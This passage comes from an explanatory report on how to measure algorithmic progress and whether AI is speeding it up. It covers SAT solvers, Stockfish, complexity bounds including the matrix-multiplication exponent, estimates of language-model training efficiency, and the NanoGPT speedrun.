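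The problems changed even more, so Grace could compare only 189 of the 1,294 problems from industry or made by hand between consecutive contests. The best time on these fell by 13% a year in the first interval and by 36% a year in the second, or 19% a year overall. For randomly generated problems, which are new for each contest but come from the same distributions, the overall reduction was 12% a year by one measure and 29% by another. Grace's summary gives a lower range of 5% to 15% a year, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

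A 19% cut in running time makes a solver about 24% faster, close to the 22% that Koch and colleagues found for mixed-integer programming. The rate of progress nearly tripled between the two intervals, within four years, when no AI agent was writing solver code. Grace doubted that the new hardware could account for the change. Three contests are too few to show which rate was normal.

Solvers improved by 9% a year on problems that initially took under a second and by 24% a year on those that took more than 100 seconds, so a contest with harder problems will tend to show faster progress even with the same solvers. Developers could also have tuned their programs to the repeated problems, which were public. Grace thought this effect was small, because solvers improved at least as much on the random problems, which nobody could have seen in advance.

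Records compiled afterwards show much faster gains. Grace reproduces a list by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva in which the time for one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold improvement. Marques-Silva chose the problems to illustrate rapid progress, and it's unclear what hardware produced the times. Another problem on the list remained unsolved in every year.

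In their time leap experiment, Fichte and colleagues gave the same problems to old solvers on a 2019 computer and modern solvers on a 1999 one. They found that algorithmic progress had at least as much effect as hardware progress. The design puts the modern solvers at a disadvantage because their developers wrote them for machines with far more memory, so the result probably understates how much modern solvers contribute on current machines. But like the study by Koch and colleagues, the experiment compares only two generations, so it doesn't show how much progress occurred each year.

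In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) had AI agents rewrite entire SAT solvers, starting from the code of the 2024 competition. The resulting solvers outperformed the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition. A series that tracks the best available solver each year therefore stops being pre-AI by 2025. A series limited to competition winners might stay pre-AI for longer, depending on what people enter.

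### Chess engines

A chess engine looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. People measure engines by their results in games, so a fixed-hardware test holds computation fixed and measures how much those results improve, the reverse of a test of solvers. An engine rated 50 Elo points above its opponent has an expected score of about 57%, counting a draw as half a win.

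Converting Elo into algorithmic efficiency requires knowing how many points a program gains when its computer runs twice as fast. A rule of thumb among chess programmers is 60 points. At that rate, a program that gains 50 points a year through software improvements becomes about 1.8 times as efficient each year. If a doubling of speed adds only 30 points, the same yearly gain makes the program more than three times as efficient. Elo is therefore useful for checking whether chess software keeps improving at the same rate, but not for comparing that rate with a SAT solver's.

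#### Ratings before fixed hardware

Grace found that the best chess programs gained around 50 rating points a year over four decades, and that about half of this gain was consistent with better hardware. For instance, the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose steadily by 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. The association ran the engines on whatever machines it used at the time.

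The estimate of one half is very uncertain. In the 1970s, the programmer Ken Thompson had versions of his chess engine Belle that searched to different depths play each other. Each extra level of depth added about 200 rating points among weaker versions and less among stronger ones. If one level had still added 200 points in the 1980s, faster hardware would explain all the progress from 1978 to 1989, a result Grace considered implausible.

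In 2008, the Swedish association moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. After subtracting estimates for the cores and the operating system, Grace attributed between 0 and 30 points to the doubling of speed, compared with 60 under the rule of thumb. Processors improved by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003. At that rate, hardware would account for about 36 of the 50 points gained each year under the rule of thumb, but at most 18 under Grace's estimate.

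Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found a similarly wide range in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attributing between 49% and 94% of the improvement in five fields, including chess and Go, to greater computing power.

Rating lists also contain breaks unrelated to progress. The Swedish association changed its hardware just as a much stronger engine, Deep Rybka 3, took first place, so its list shows a single jump with two causes. Deep Rybka 3 was a real advance, since it also rose sharply on lists that had kept their hardware, but Grace saw hardly any further progress up to 2013. On another list, all the leading engines lost around 200 points at the start of 2012, apparently because its operators adjusted their method.

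#### Stockfish from 2013 to 2026

The record for Stockfish, an open-source engine, avoids most of these problems. METR's data come from a third party who plays 20,000 games between each development version and Stockfish 15, all on the same machine with the same time limit. With so many games, chance should rarely shift a version's measured rating by more than about five points when the two engines are close in strength.

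From 2013 to 2026, Stockfish gained about 675 points, or around 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration up to August 2026. Grace reported the same pace for the previous four decades, but that figure includes gains from hardware. If hardware accounted for half of it, chess software has improved about twice as fast since 2013 as it did before, and the change would have begun years before language models could program. The two records use different opponents and conditions, so the comparison is only approximate.

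Testing against a fixed opponent can also hide progress, because two nearly perfect engines will mostly draw, whatever the difference between their algorithms. As Stockfish approaches that point, its rating will flatten even if it needs less and less computation to play equally well.

The label "pre-AI" is harder to apply to the chess engine Stockfish. Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions using rules that people had written for things such as how much a bishop is worth or how exposed a king is. It then adopted a small neural network that had learned to score positions from millions of examples. Neural networks are normally slower than such rules, but a single chess move changes only a few of this network's inputs, so Stockfish recalculates the part they affect and reuses the rest. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

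A fixed-hardware test measures the computation Stockfish uses during a game but leaves out what its developers used to train the network. Part of the measured progress since 2020 therefore comes from shifting computation from the game to training beforehand. Solver series also leave out the computing time developers use for tuning, but in chess, computation done in advance became a central part of the method.

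A baseline that excludes machine learning therefore covers only the seven years from 2013 to 2020. A baseline that excludes only programming done by AI can extend to 2025, but its slope includes any gains from the network.

By August 2026, only one change to the main version of Stockfish had credited a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster. By the rule of thumb, that speedup is worth about half an Elo point, far too little to detect in 20,000 games. The count excludes any changes whose contributors used a language model without mentioning it, though those improvements would still affect the ratings.

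## Proved bounds and counts of improved algorithms

The result of a timed test of a solver or chess engine holds only for the machine and problems used. For many textbook problems, mathematicians can instead prove how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. Comparing a proof from 1969 with one from 2026 doesn't require recompiling old code, so records of proofs can go back further than any solver series.

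### From complexity to speed-up

An algorithm's worst-case time complexity describes how many steps it needs on the least favourable input of a given size. The maximum subarray problem, for example, is to find the run of consecutive days with the highest total in a list of daily gains and losses. The obvious method adds up every run. A list of n days has about n²/2 runs, each up to n days long, so the work grows as n³. According to Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 and soon reduced the work to n², Shamos reached n log n, and in 1982 Kadane found a method that takes about n steps. Nobody can improve on that complexity, because an algorithm has to look at every number at least once.

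How much this progress is worth depends on n. Going from n³ to n makes the calculation a million times shorter for a list of a thousand numbers, and a trillion times shorter for a list of a million. Sherry and Thompson convert such ratios into yearly rates with the formula

(old steps / new steps)^(1/t) − 1

where t is the number of years. Spread over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, the gain comes to 39% a year for a thousand numbers and 93% a year for a million. But all of it came in the first five years, and the rate since 1982 has been zero.

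Complexity also ignores constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 4n steps counts the same as one that takes n. This would exaggerate progress if better algorithms usually had larger constants. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the constants for the first and last algorithms in 65% of their cases and found that including them hardly changed the gains. They caution that the remaining algorithms, such as those for matrix multiplication, may be different.

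### A census of 113 algorithm families

Sherry and Thompson drew on 57 textbooks from 11 subfields of computer science and on 1,137 research papers. They grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into 113 families, with about eight algorithms in each. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case complexity for its family. They found 163 improvements, an average of 1.44 per family, not counting each family's first algorithm.

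Almost half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The fast-improving families typically began with an exponential-time algorithm and later gained one that avoided exponential time. One example is the optimal binary search tree, a way of arranging data for quick lookup. In 1971 Knuth replaced an exponential method with a cubic one, and Hu and Tucker reached n log n in the same year. No exact method has lowered the complexity since.

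For inputs of a thousand items, the median algorithm family improved by 6% a year, and 18% of families improved faster than processors did on the SPECint record from 1978 to 2017. For a billion items, the median was 28% a year, and 43% of families improved faster than processors.

The counts also depend on how researchers divide problems into families. An earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, drew on as many textbooks and papers as the published article but had 128 families. The average number of improvements per family and the share that beat hardware were almost the same in both versions. However, the share of known families that researchers improved during the 1970s was 30% in the draft and 34% in the published article. An effect of AI would have to be larger than these four percentage points to be distinguishable from such revisions.

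Both versions peak in the 1970s. In the published one, researchers also founded 23 new families that decade, and both rates then fell. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms were already optimal, that researchers had made the easy discoveries, or that they had turned to approximate algorithms, which the census leaves out. They add that slow progress on exact algorithms may instead have pushed researchers towards approximation.

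### What approximate algorithms change

An approximate algorithm gives an answer within a known margin of the correct one. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Every known exact algorithm takes exponential time, and solving one case with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, compare exact solving with an approximate algorithm whose work grows as the cube of the number of stops. It guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest and can handle 100,000 stops in minutes.

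Li and colleagues collected 332 approximate algorithms and looked for gains across 118 problems, most of them from the earlier census. Approximation significantly lowered the complexity of only about a fifth of the problems. For 85% to 90% of them, it brought no noticeable speed-up at any problem size or margin of error studied. But researchers have used it to improve 8% to 12% of the problems in every decade since the 1970s, and the field is still growing. Work on parallel algorithms, which divide a task among processors, peaked in the 1980s.

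The slowdown after the 1970s therefore partly reflects what Sherry and Thompson chose to count, but approximation helps too few problems to explain all of it. Li and colleagues cite an analysis that found that about half of the problems already have exact algorithms of optimal complexity. Neither people nor AI systems can improve on that complexity, so the count of improvements could keep falling simply because fewer problems remain open.

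The new study can't show whether AI has changed the pace of algorithmic progress, because its estimates for the 2020s assume that the rest of the decade will follow a similar trajectory to the 2010s.

### The matrix-multiplication exponent

The best-known record for a single problem is for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method multiplies two n × n matrices with n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The four entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the method can be repeated at every level. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven, so the work grows as n to the power log 7 / log 2, or about 2.8074.

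The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that algorithms can approach in the number of steps they take to multiply two n × n matrices. Every new algorithm gives an upper bound on ω. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries.

In 1986 Strassen introduced the laser method, which lowered the bound to 2.48, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). The method starts from a different kind of product that takes little computation, and extracts a large matrix multiplication from many copies of it. Coppersmith and Winograd refined the method and reached 2.3755 in 1990. Progress then nearly stopped. *How much has discovery accelerated?* counts six improvements after 2010, which together lowered the bound from 2.3737 to 2.371339 in 2024. One of them, by Alman and Vassilevska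 Williams, lowered it from 2.37287 to 2.37286.

If only the exponent mattered, those six improvements would save about 2% of the work for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns. In practice they save nothing, because the constant factors are enormous. Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors. So since 1990, this series has measured what mathematicians know about the limits of computation, not the efficiency of any program in use.

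#### AI results for matrices of fixed size

AI systems found better ways to multiply small matrices while this bound barely improved. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor found schemes for many fixed sizes that used fewer multiplications than the best known ones. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method, applied twice, needs 49, as Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*.

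These results imply only weak bounds on ω. If a scheme multiplies n × n matrices with r multiplications, then ω is at most log r / log n (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, 2026). AlphaEvolve's 4 × 4 scheme uses 48 multiplications, which gives a bound of about 2.79, weaker than the 2.7799 that Bini and others reached in 1979. A 4 × 4 scheme would have needed 26 multiplications or fewer to beat the bound from 2024.

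Some practical gains don't affect the exponent. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models, which made the routine 23% faster and shortened training by 1%.

#### From August to November 2026

In August 2026 METR observed that every step in the record of bounds on the matrix multiplication exponent was a human proof, and saw no acceleration. That same month, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound to 2.371177. The current form of the laser method turns the search for a bound into an optimization problem, and any valid solution proves a bound. The team, from Google DeepMind and three universities, reformulated the problem to run on graphics processors, which let them adjust about 7 million parameters instead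 of 25,000. The reformulation and a new optimization program produced about 60% of the gain, and AlphaEvolve's improvements to that program produced the rest.

The total improvement was 0.00016, smaller than the one before it. Dupont and colleagues expected that larger improvements would probably need new mathematical ideas. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) achieved a further improvement of 0.00002 with the old approach.

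By then an OpenAI model had found a new approach. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) cites two OpenAI preprints, one dated 24 September with a bound below 2.258 and one dated 2 October with a bound of 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI released the second result on 6 October. The bound fell 28 times as far as it had between 1990 and August 2026.

The new proof starts from the multiplication of polynomials. Multiplying one with a coefficients by one with b coefficients takes only a + b − 1 multiplications instead of a × b, which makes polynomials a cheap source of products. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a separate proof that shows where 9/4 comes from. Pass packs polynomials together so that c multiplications yield c + 2 results, at the price of making some inputs longer by a factor of about 1 + 3/c. Repeating this gives any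 exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 9/4.

Programmers can't use either version yet. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI's proof comes with a formalization in the proof-checking language Lean but gives no matrix size at which the method would compete with existing algorithms. Pass does construct an explicit algorithm but calls it "galactic" because of its enormous constants.

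On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that no matrix multiplication algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. Any circuit for the task needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). The Lean version covers only circuits without division, which is enough for the bound to apply to ω as Amanov and colleagues define it. The proof contradicts *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* (2026), an October preprint that puts ω at 2. OpenAI's two results together put the exponent at exactly 9/4, which would end the series of improvements after 57 years.

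The November paper also contained a lower bound, which OpenAI had not announced, on the size of circuits that check a list for duplicates. Researchers had been stuck on bounds of this kind since the early 1970s. Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed the result while reading the paper, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. A count of discoveries can include only those that somebody has noticed, and noticing them becomes harder when a company releases hundreds of manuscripts at once.

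### Long histories without a steady slope

The table converts selected bounds into speed-ups for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors. Each speed-up is 10,000 raised to the power of the drop in the bound from the row above. The first row compares Strassen's method with the textbook method.

| Date | Bound on ω | Found by | Speed-up on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | Strassen | 5.9 |
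| 1979 | 2.7799 | Bini and others | 1.3 |
| 1986 | 2.48 | Strassen | 16 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.6 |
| 2010 | 2.3737 | Stothers | 1.02 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | Alman and others | 1.02 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | DeepMind and others, with AlphaEvolve | 1.0015 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI's model | 3.1 |

From 1969 to 1990, the bound fell by about 0.021 a year. From 2010 to 2024, it fell about 120 times more slowly. The average from 1969 to 2024 was 0.008 a year, which fits neither period. The drop of October 2026 looks enormous if the counterfactual is an extension of the recent trend, but the bound fell more than twice as far between 1979 and 1986, by 0.30, without AI. The evidence that AI caused the latest drop is that a model wrote the proof, and this evidence does not depend on the earlier rates.

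Choosing a series after seeing the results makes the comparison even less reliable. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, as Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI*, and anyone who chooses afterward is likely to pick a series that improved.

Counting improvements ignores their size. By Sherry and Thompson's rule, the August step of 0.00016 and the October drop of 0.12 would each count as one improvement. All 113 families together had only about two improvements a year from 1940 to 2019, so a year with four would not be unusual. A typical family had one or two improvements, so a change of pace in a single family is hard to tell from the usual wait between discoveries.

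## Training efficiency of AI models estimated from published results

For AI models, algorithmic efficiency usually means training efficiency, or how little computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. It excludes the computation used to run the model after training. Researchers give the rate of progress either as a factor per year or as a halving time, which is how long it takes for the required computation to fall by half. A factor of 3 per year equals a halving time of about seven and a half months.

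Past growth in training efficiency would be the most direct baseline for judging whether AI is speeding up AI research. But *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of that growth ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the highest rate is nearly four times the lowest.

### Retraining image classifiers

To obtain their 44-fold gain from 2012 to 2019, Hernandez and Brown trained published models from scratch, using openly available code. They noted when each model first matched the accuracy of AlexNet, whose top five labels included the right one for 79.1% of the test images. They then calculated the computation used in training by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it.

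After AlexNet, five designs in turn held the record for training efficiency. The first, GoogLeNet, was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet. It needed one-eleventh as many passes over the training data, but each pass took 2.6 times as many operations. The next four designs reached 11, 21, 25 and 44 times AlexNet's efficiency.

The result depends somewhat on how long AlexNet's designers trained it. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold and the doubling time only a month or two longer.

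The choice of target matters more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculate that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. New designs save little computation on an easy target because old designs need only a little more to reach it. If the target is so hard that an old design would never reach it, however long it trained, the saving has no limit.

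### Fitting an equation to published models

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to the published results of many image classifiers, so they did not have to choose a single target. They estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of four to 25 months. They left out models designed by automated search because these probably respond differently to extra computation. Excluding them also keeps one early form of automated research out of the baseline.

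The usual baseline for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They analysed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same collections of text. The measure of performance was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. Earlier research had shown how loss falls as developers increase the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the amount of training text. Ho and colleagues added progress over time:

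L = L₀ + A / (N·e^(g·t))^α + B / (D·e^(h·t))^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of text and t the time in years. L₀ is the loss that no model can get below. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. The exponents α and β set how quickly more parameters and more text reduce the loss. Each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by e^g and the amount of text by e^h. Ho and colleagues set L₀ to zero because their data were too noisy to estimate it, and found that this hardly changed the result.

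Training takes roughly 6·N·D operations, so efficiency grows at the combined rate g + h, and the halving time is ln 2 / (g + h). The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, which is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, often rounded to 3. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly 2 to 6 times a year, the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a recalculation with updated data widened the interval to 1.5–64 times a year.

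Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues warn that they did not observe a gain as large as 10,000 times in their data, and that some innovations may bring little benefit to small models.

#### The search for a change of slope

The formula assumes a constant rate of progress, so it can't reveal brief accelerations. To look for a lasting acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted separate rates before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was slightly faster after each date, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

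They found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and no clear slowdown after the Transformer. But the test was too weak to rule out smaller changes, so the steady slope up to 2023 is partly an assumption. None of the tested dates falls in the years when programmers began using language models widely.

#### Bias from how companies choose their data

Another problem is that the formula treats all laboratories' algorithms as equally good in any given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories differ, and that they choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. A laboratory with excellent algorithms might outperform its competitors with a modest amount of data. The formula would then underestimate the benefit of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passing of time.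 The error is reversed if the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data.

In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 93% or 16.5%, depending on which of these patterns held. The exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, but Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would lengthen the halving time from eight months to about six years. Whitfill calls the argument a first pass because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models they analysed.

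### Gains that grow with computing scale

Experiments can avoid this kind of bias. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half of the computation. All of them together made a modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading earlier design, although the separate gains multiply to 21.7 times. Even when the researchers included published estimates for innovations they had not tested, the total gain stayed below 100 times, far short of 22,000.

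To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer, where C is the number of training operations. A Transformer therefore needs a number of operations proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72, to match an LSTM trained with C operations. The reduction factor grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's computation increases tenfold. By these fits, a Transformer needs about 7 times fewer operations than an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶, and about 350 times fewer than one trained with 1.3 × 10²², which Gundlach and colleagues take as the typical scale of notable models in 2023.

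The other gain that depends on scale came from dividing computation better between model size and the amount of training text. Developers had followed advice from 2020 to put most additional computation into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with the Chinchilla model that the amount of text should grow as fast as model size. This correction makes little difference for small models but cuts the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale.

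Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain in training efficiency by 2023 at 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of inventions may therefore have come from these two, which became more useful as companies bought more computing power.

#### One history with two slopes

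The consequences for a baseline are easiest to see in an example. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the innovations made between 2012 and 2023 improved efficiency about 20 times for an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations, and 3,360 times for one trained with 1.3 × 10²². Spread evenly over 11 years, these gains become:

20^(1/11) ≈ 1.31

3,360^(1/11) ≈ 2.09

At the smaller scale, efficiency grew by 31% a year and doubled every two and a half years. At the larger scale, it grew by 109% a year and doubled every 11 months. The logarithmic slope is 2.7 times as steep at the larger scale, even though the inventions and their dates are the same. An analyst who took a baseline from small models and then switched to large ones would see the pace of progress more than double solely because of the change in scale.

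Following the largest models of each year also mixes the two effects. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of the results by Gundlach and colleagues, extended to 2025. On these figures, efficiency rose between 2017 and 2025 by a factor of 21,400 (doubling about every seven months) if the scale of training grew as it actually did, but by a factor of only 155 (doubling about every 13 months) if it stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

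The average yearly gain also depends on the starting date. Much of the gain came from the Transformer, a design introduced in 2017, so including more of the years before it lowers the average. Forethought's larger figure amounts to about 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI uses a total gain of similar size from the same research but gets 2.23 times a year, which implies a period of about 12 years.

#### Dependence on the reference algorithm

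Suppose a company trains a larger model every year but always uses the same design, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, in which only part of the network processes each word. Gundlach and colleagues treat each of these models as twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of progress relative to that baseline is zero. The same models appear to become 63% more efficient every year if the baseline is an LSTM.

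A series therefore needs a fixed reference algorithm as well as a stated scale. Even the rate of zero is uncertain, because Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale. One estimates a 7-fold advantage at 10²² operations, and the other estimates a 20-fold advantage at 10²⁰.

#### How firm the evidence is

Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain of 485 to 35,860 times, or about 1.8 to 2.6 times a year. The two main changes still accounted for most of the gain in these tests. The finding that the slope depends on scale is therefore better supported than any particular slope.

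Dependence on scale can't explain all of the improvement in models either. Epoch AI notes that models recently improved over a year in which their training compute hardly grew, and it considers better data a more likely reason.

If efficiency gains depend on scale, slower growth in computing power would reduce measured progress in algorithms even if researchers kept having equally good ideas. The slowdown could hide a real contribution from AI, and a burst of spending on computers could be mistaken for one.

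### Better data or better algorithms

Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models needed less text because their algorithms learned more from it or because the text was better. Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

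At the largest scale, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate savings would give 44. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because their effects on test scores nearly add up, but the joint result suggests that the savings in computation overlap.

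They also give reasons why their rate is lower than the usual 3 times a year. Many changes to models help only at larger scales, and some make large training runs possible rather than cheaper. Better data, however, may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. The choice of test also matters, since selecting educational web pages helps with general knowledge questions but might do little for programming.

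Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most of the measured gains to data but sees signs that changes to the algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Developers also increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, so AI can raise measured efficiency even when people do all of the research. This makes it harder to say when the pre-AI period ended.

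### Estimates for recent models

The fastest estimates cover models released since 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of several levels of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before them. The median slope was a 16-fold fall per year in the computation needed. An average weighted toward the levels the author trusted most was 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

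These figures measure how efficiently developers can match a level of capability that some model already has. Later developers can do this with little computation by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training computation. Such comparisons usually leave out the computation used to train the larger model, without which the small one could not exist.

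Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, excluded distilled models and found a central rate of 6 times a year. They used an index that combines many tests into one capability score, and assumed that the score rises by k each time training computation grows by a factor of e. If better algorithms raise the score by Δb in a year with computation held fixed, efficiency improves by a factor of

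e^(Δb/k)

The average values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k give a rate of about 5.9 times a year. But the estimate of k comes from only three families of models, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA. The family that benefited least from extra computation gives a rate of 20 times a year, because more of the improvement is then attributed to algorithms. The family that benefited most gives 4 times. Using the models with the best algorithms at each date, rather than the most capable models, raises the central estimate from 6 to 9 times a year.

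Estimates for small models are lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The paper cautions that a fuller measure would include performance on practical tasks and the effect of scale.

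Comparing costs gives a similar total from a different mix of causes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, notes that training a model as good as GPT-2 once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73. The author attributes a factor of about 6 to cheaper hardware. That leaves a factor of roughly 100, or 1.9 times a year, for better data, algorithms and code.

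| Estimate | Models | What it measures | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Small retrained models, scored on easy questions | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Text prediction, extrapolated to the 2023 scale | 2.1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | Training time to match GPT-2 | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Text prediction, fitted to published models | 2.7 |
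| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Capability score, without distilled models | 6 |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up, including distillation and later training | 16–60 |

Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency improves 10-fold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The estimate is based on judgement and several of the estimates in the table.

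Similar estimates can mislead when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three rates of 3 to 4 times a year and argues that they describe different things. One is the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. Another is for the cost of running models, which probably fell mostly because of distillation. The third is a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which includes gains from running models more efficiently on the hardware.

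Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%, then its engineers restore it to 60%. The company might record this recovery as a 1.5-fold improvement in its software. A count of training operations would already include the gain as additional computation, so adding the company's figure would count it twice.

Joining estimates from different periods could make progress appear to accelerate in the same way. If efficiency grew 2.7 times a year up to 2023 and 16 times a year afterwards, its logarithmic slope would have become almost three times as steep just as AI began to write much of the code. But the earlier figure covers pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, while the later one also includes distillation and post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.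 Epoch AI considers it possible that the rise of post-training sped up progress, but companies publish too little about the computation they use for it for outsiders to estimate a trend.

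## Public contests with dated records

Estimates of training efficiency vary so widely partly because researchers have to reconstruct them from whatever developers published. Public contests avoid much of this problem. The organisers fix the target and the hardware in advance, and each record has a date, usually with working code and the contributors' names. METR included three such contests when it looked for a recent change of pace: two speedruns, in which people train an AI model to a set standard as fast as they can, and the Hutter Prize for compressing text.

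### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. In May 2024, the researcher Andrej Karpathy reached about that loss in 45 minutes while reproducing the smallest version of GPT-2, and his run became the first record.

According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's documentation from early 2025, contestants may change almost anything about the model and its training, but not the text or the way it is split into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. In January 2025 one contestant split the text differently and reached 2.77 minutes, when the record was just under three minutes. The organisers published the run but did not count it. Results vary by chance, so contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance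 level, that their average loss meets the target.

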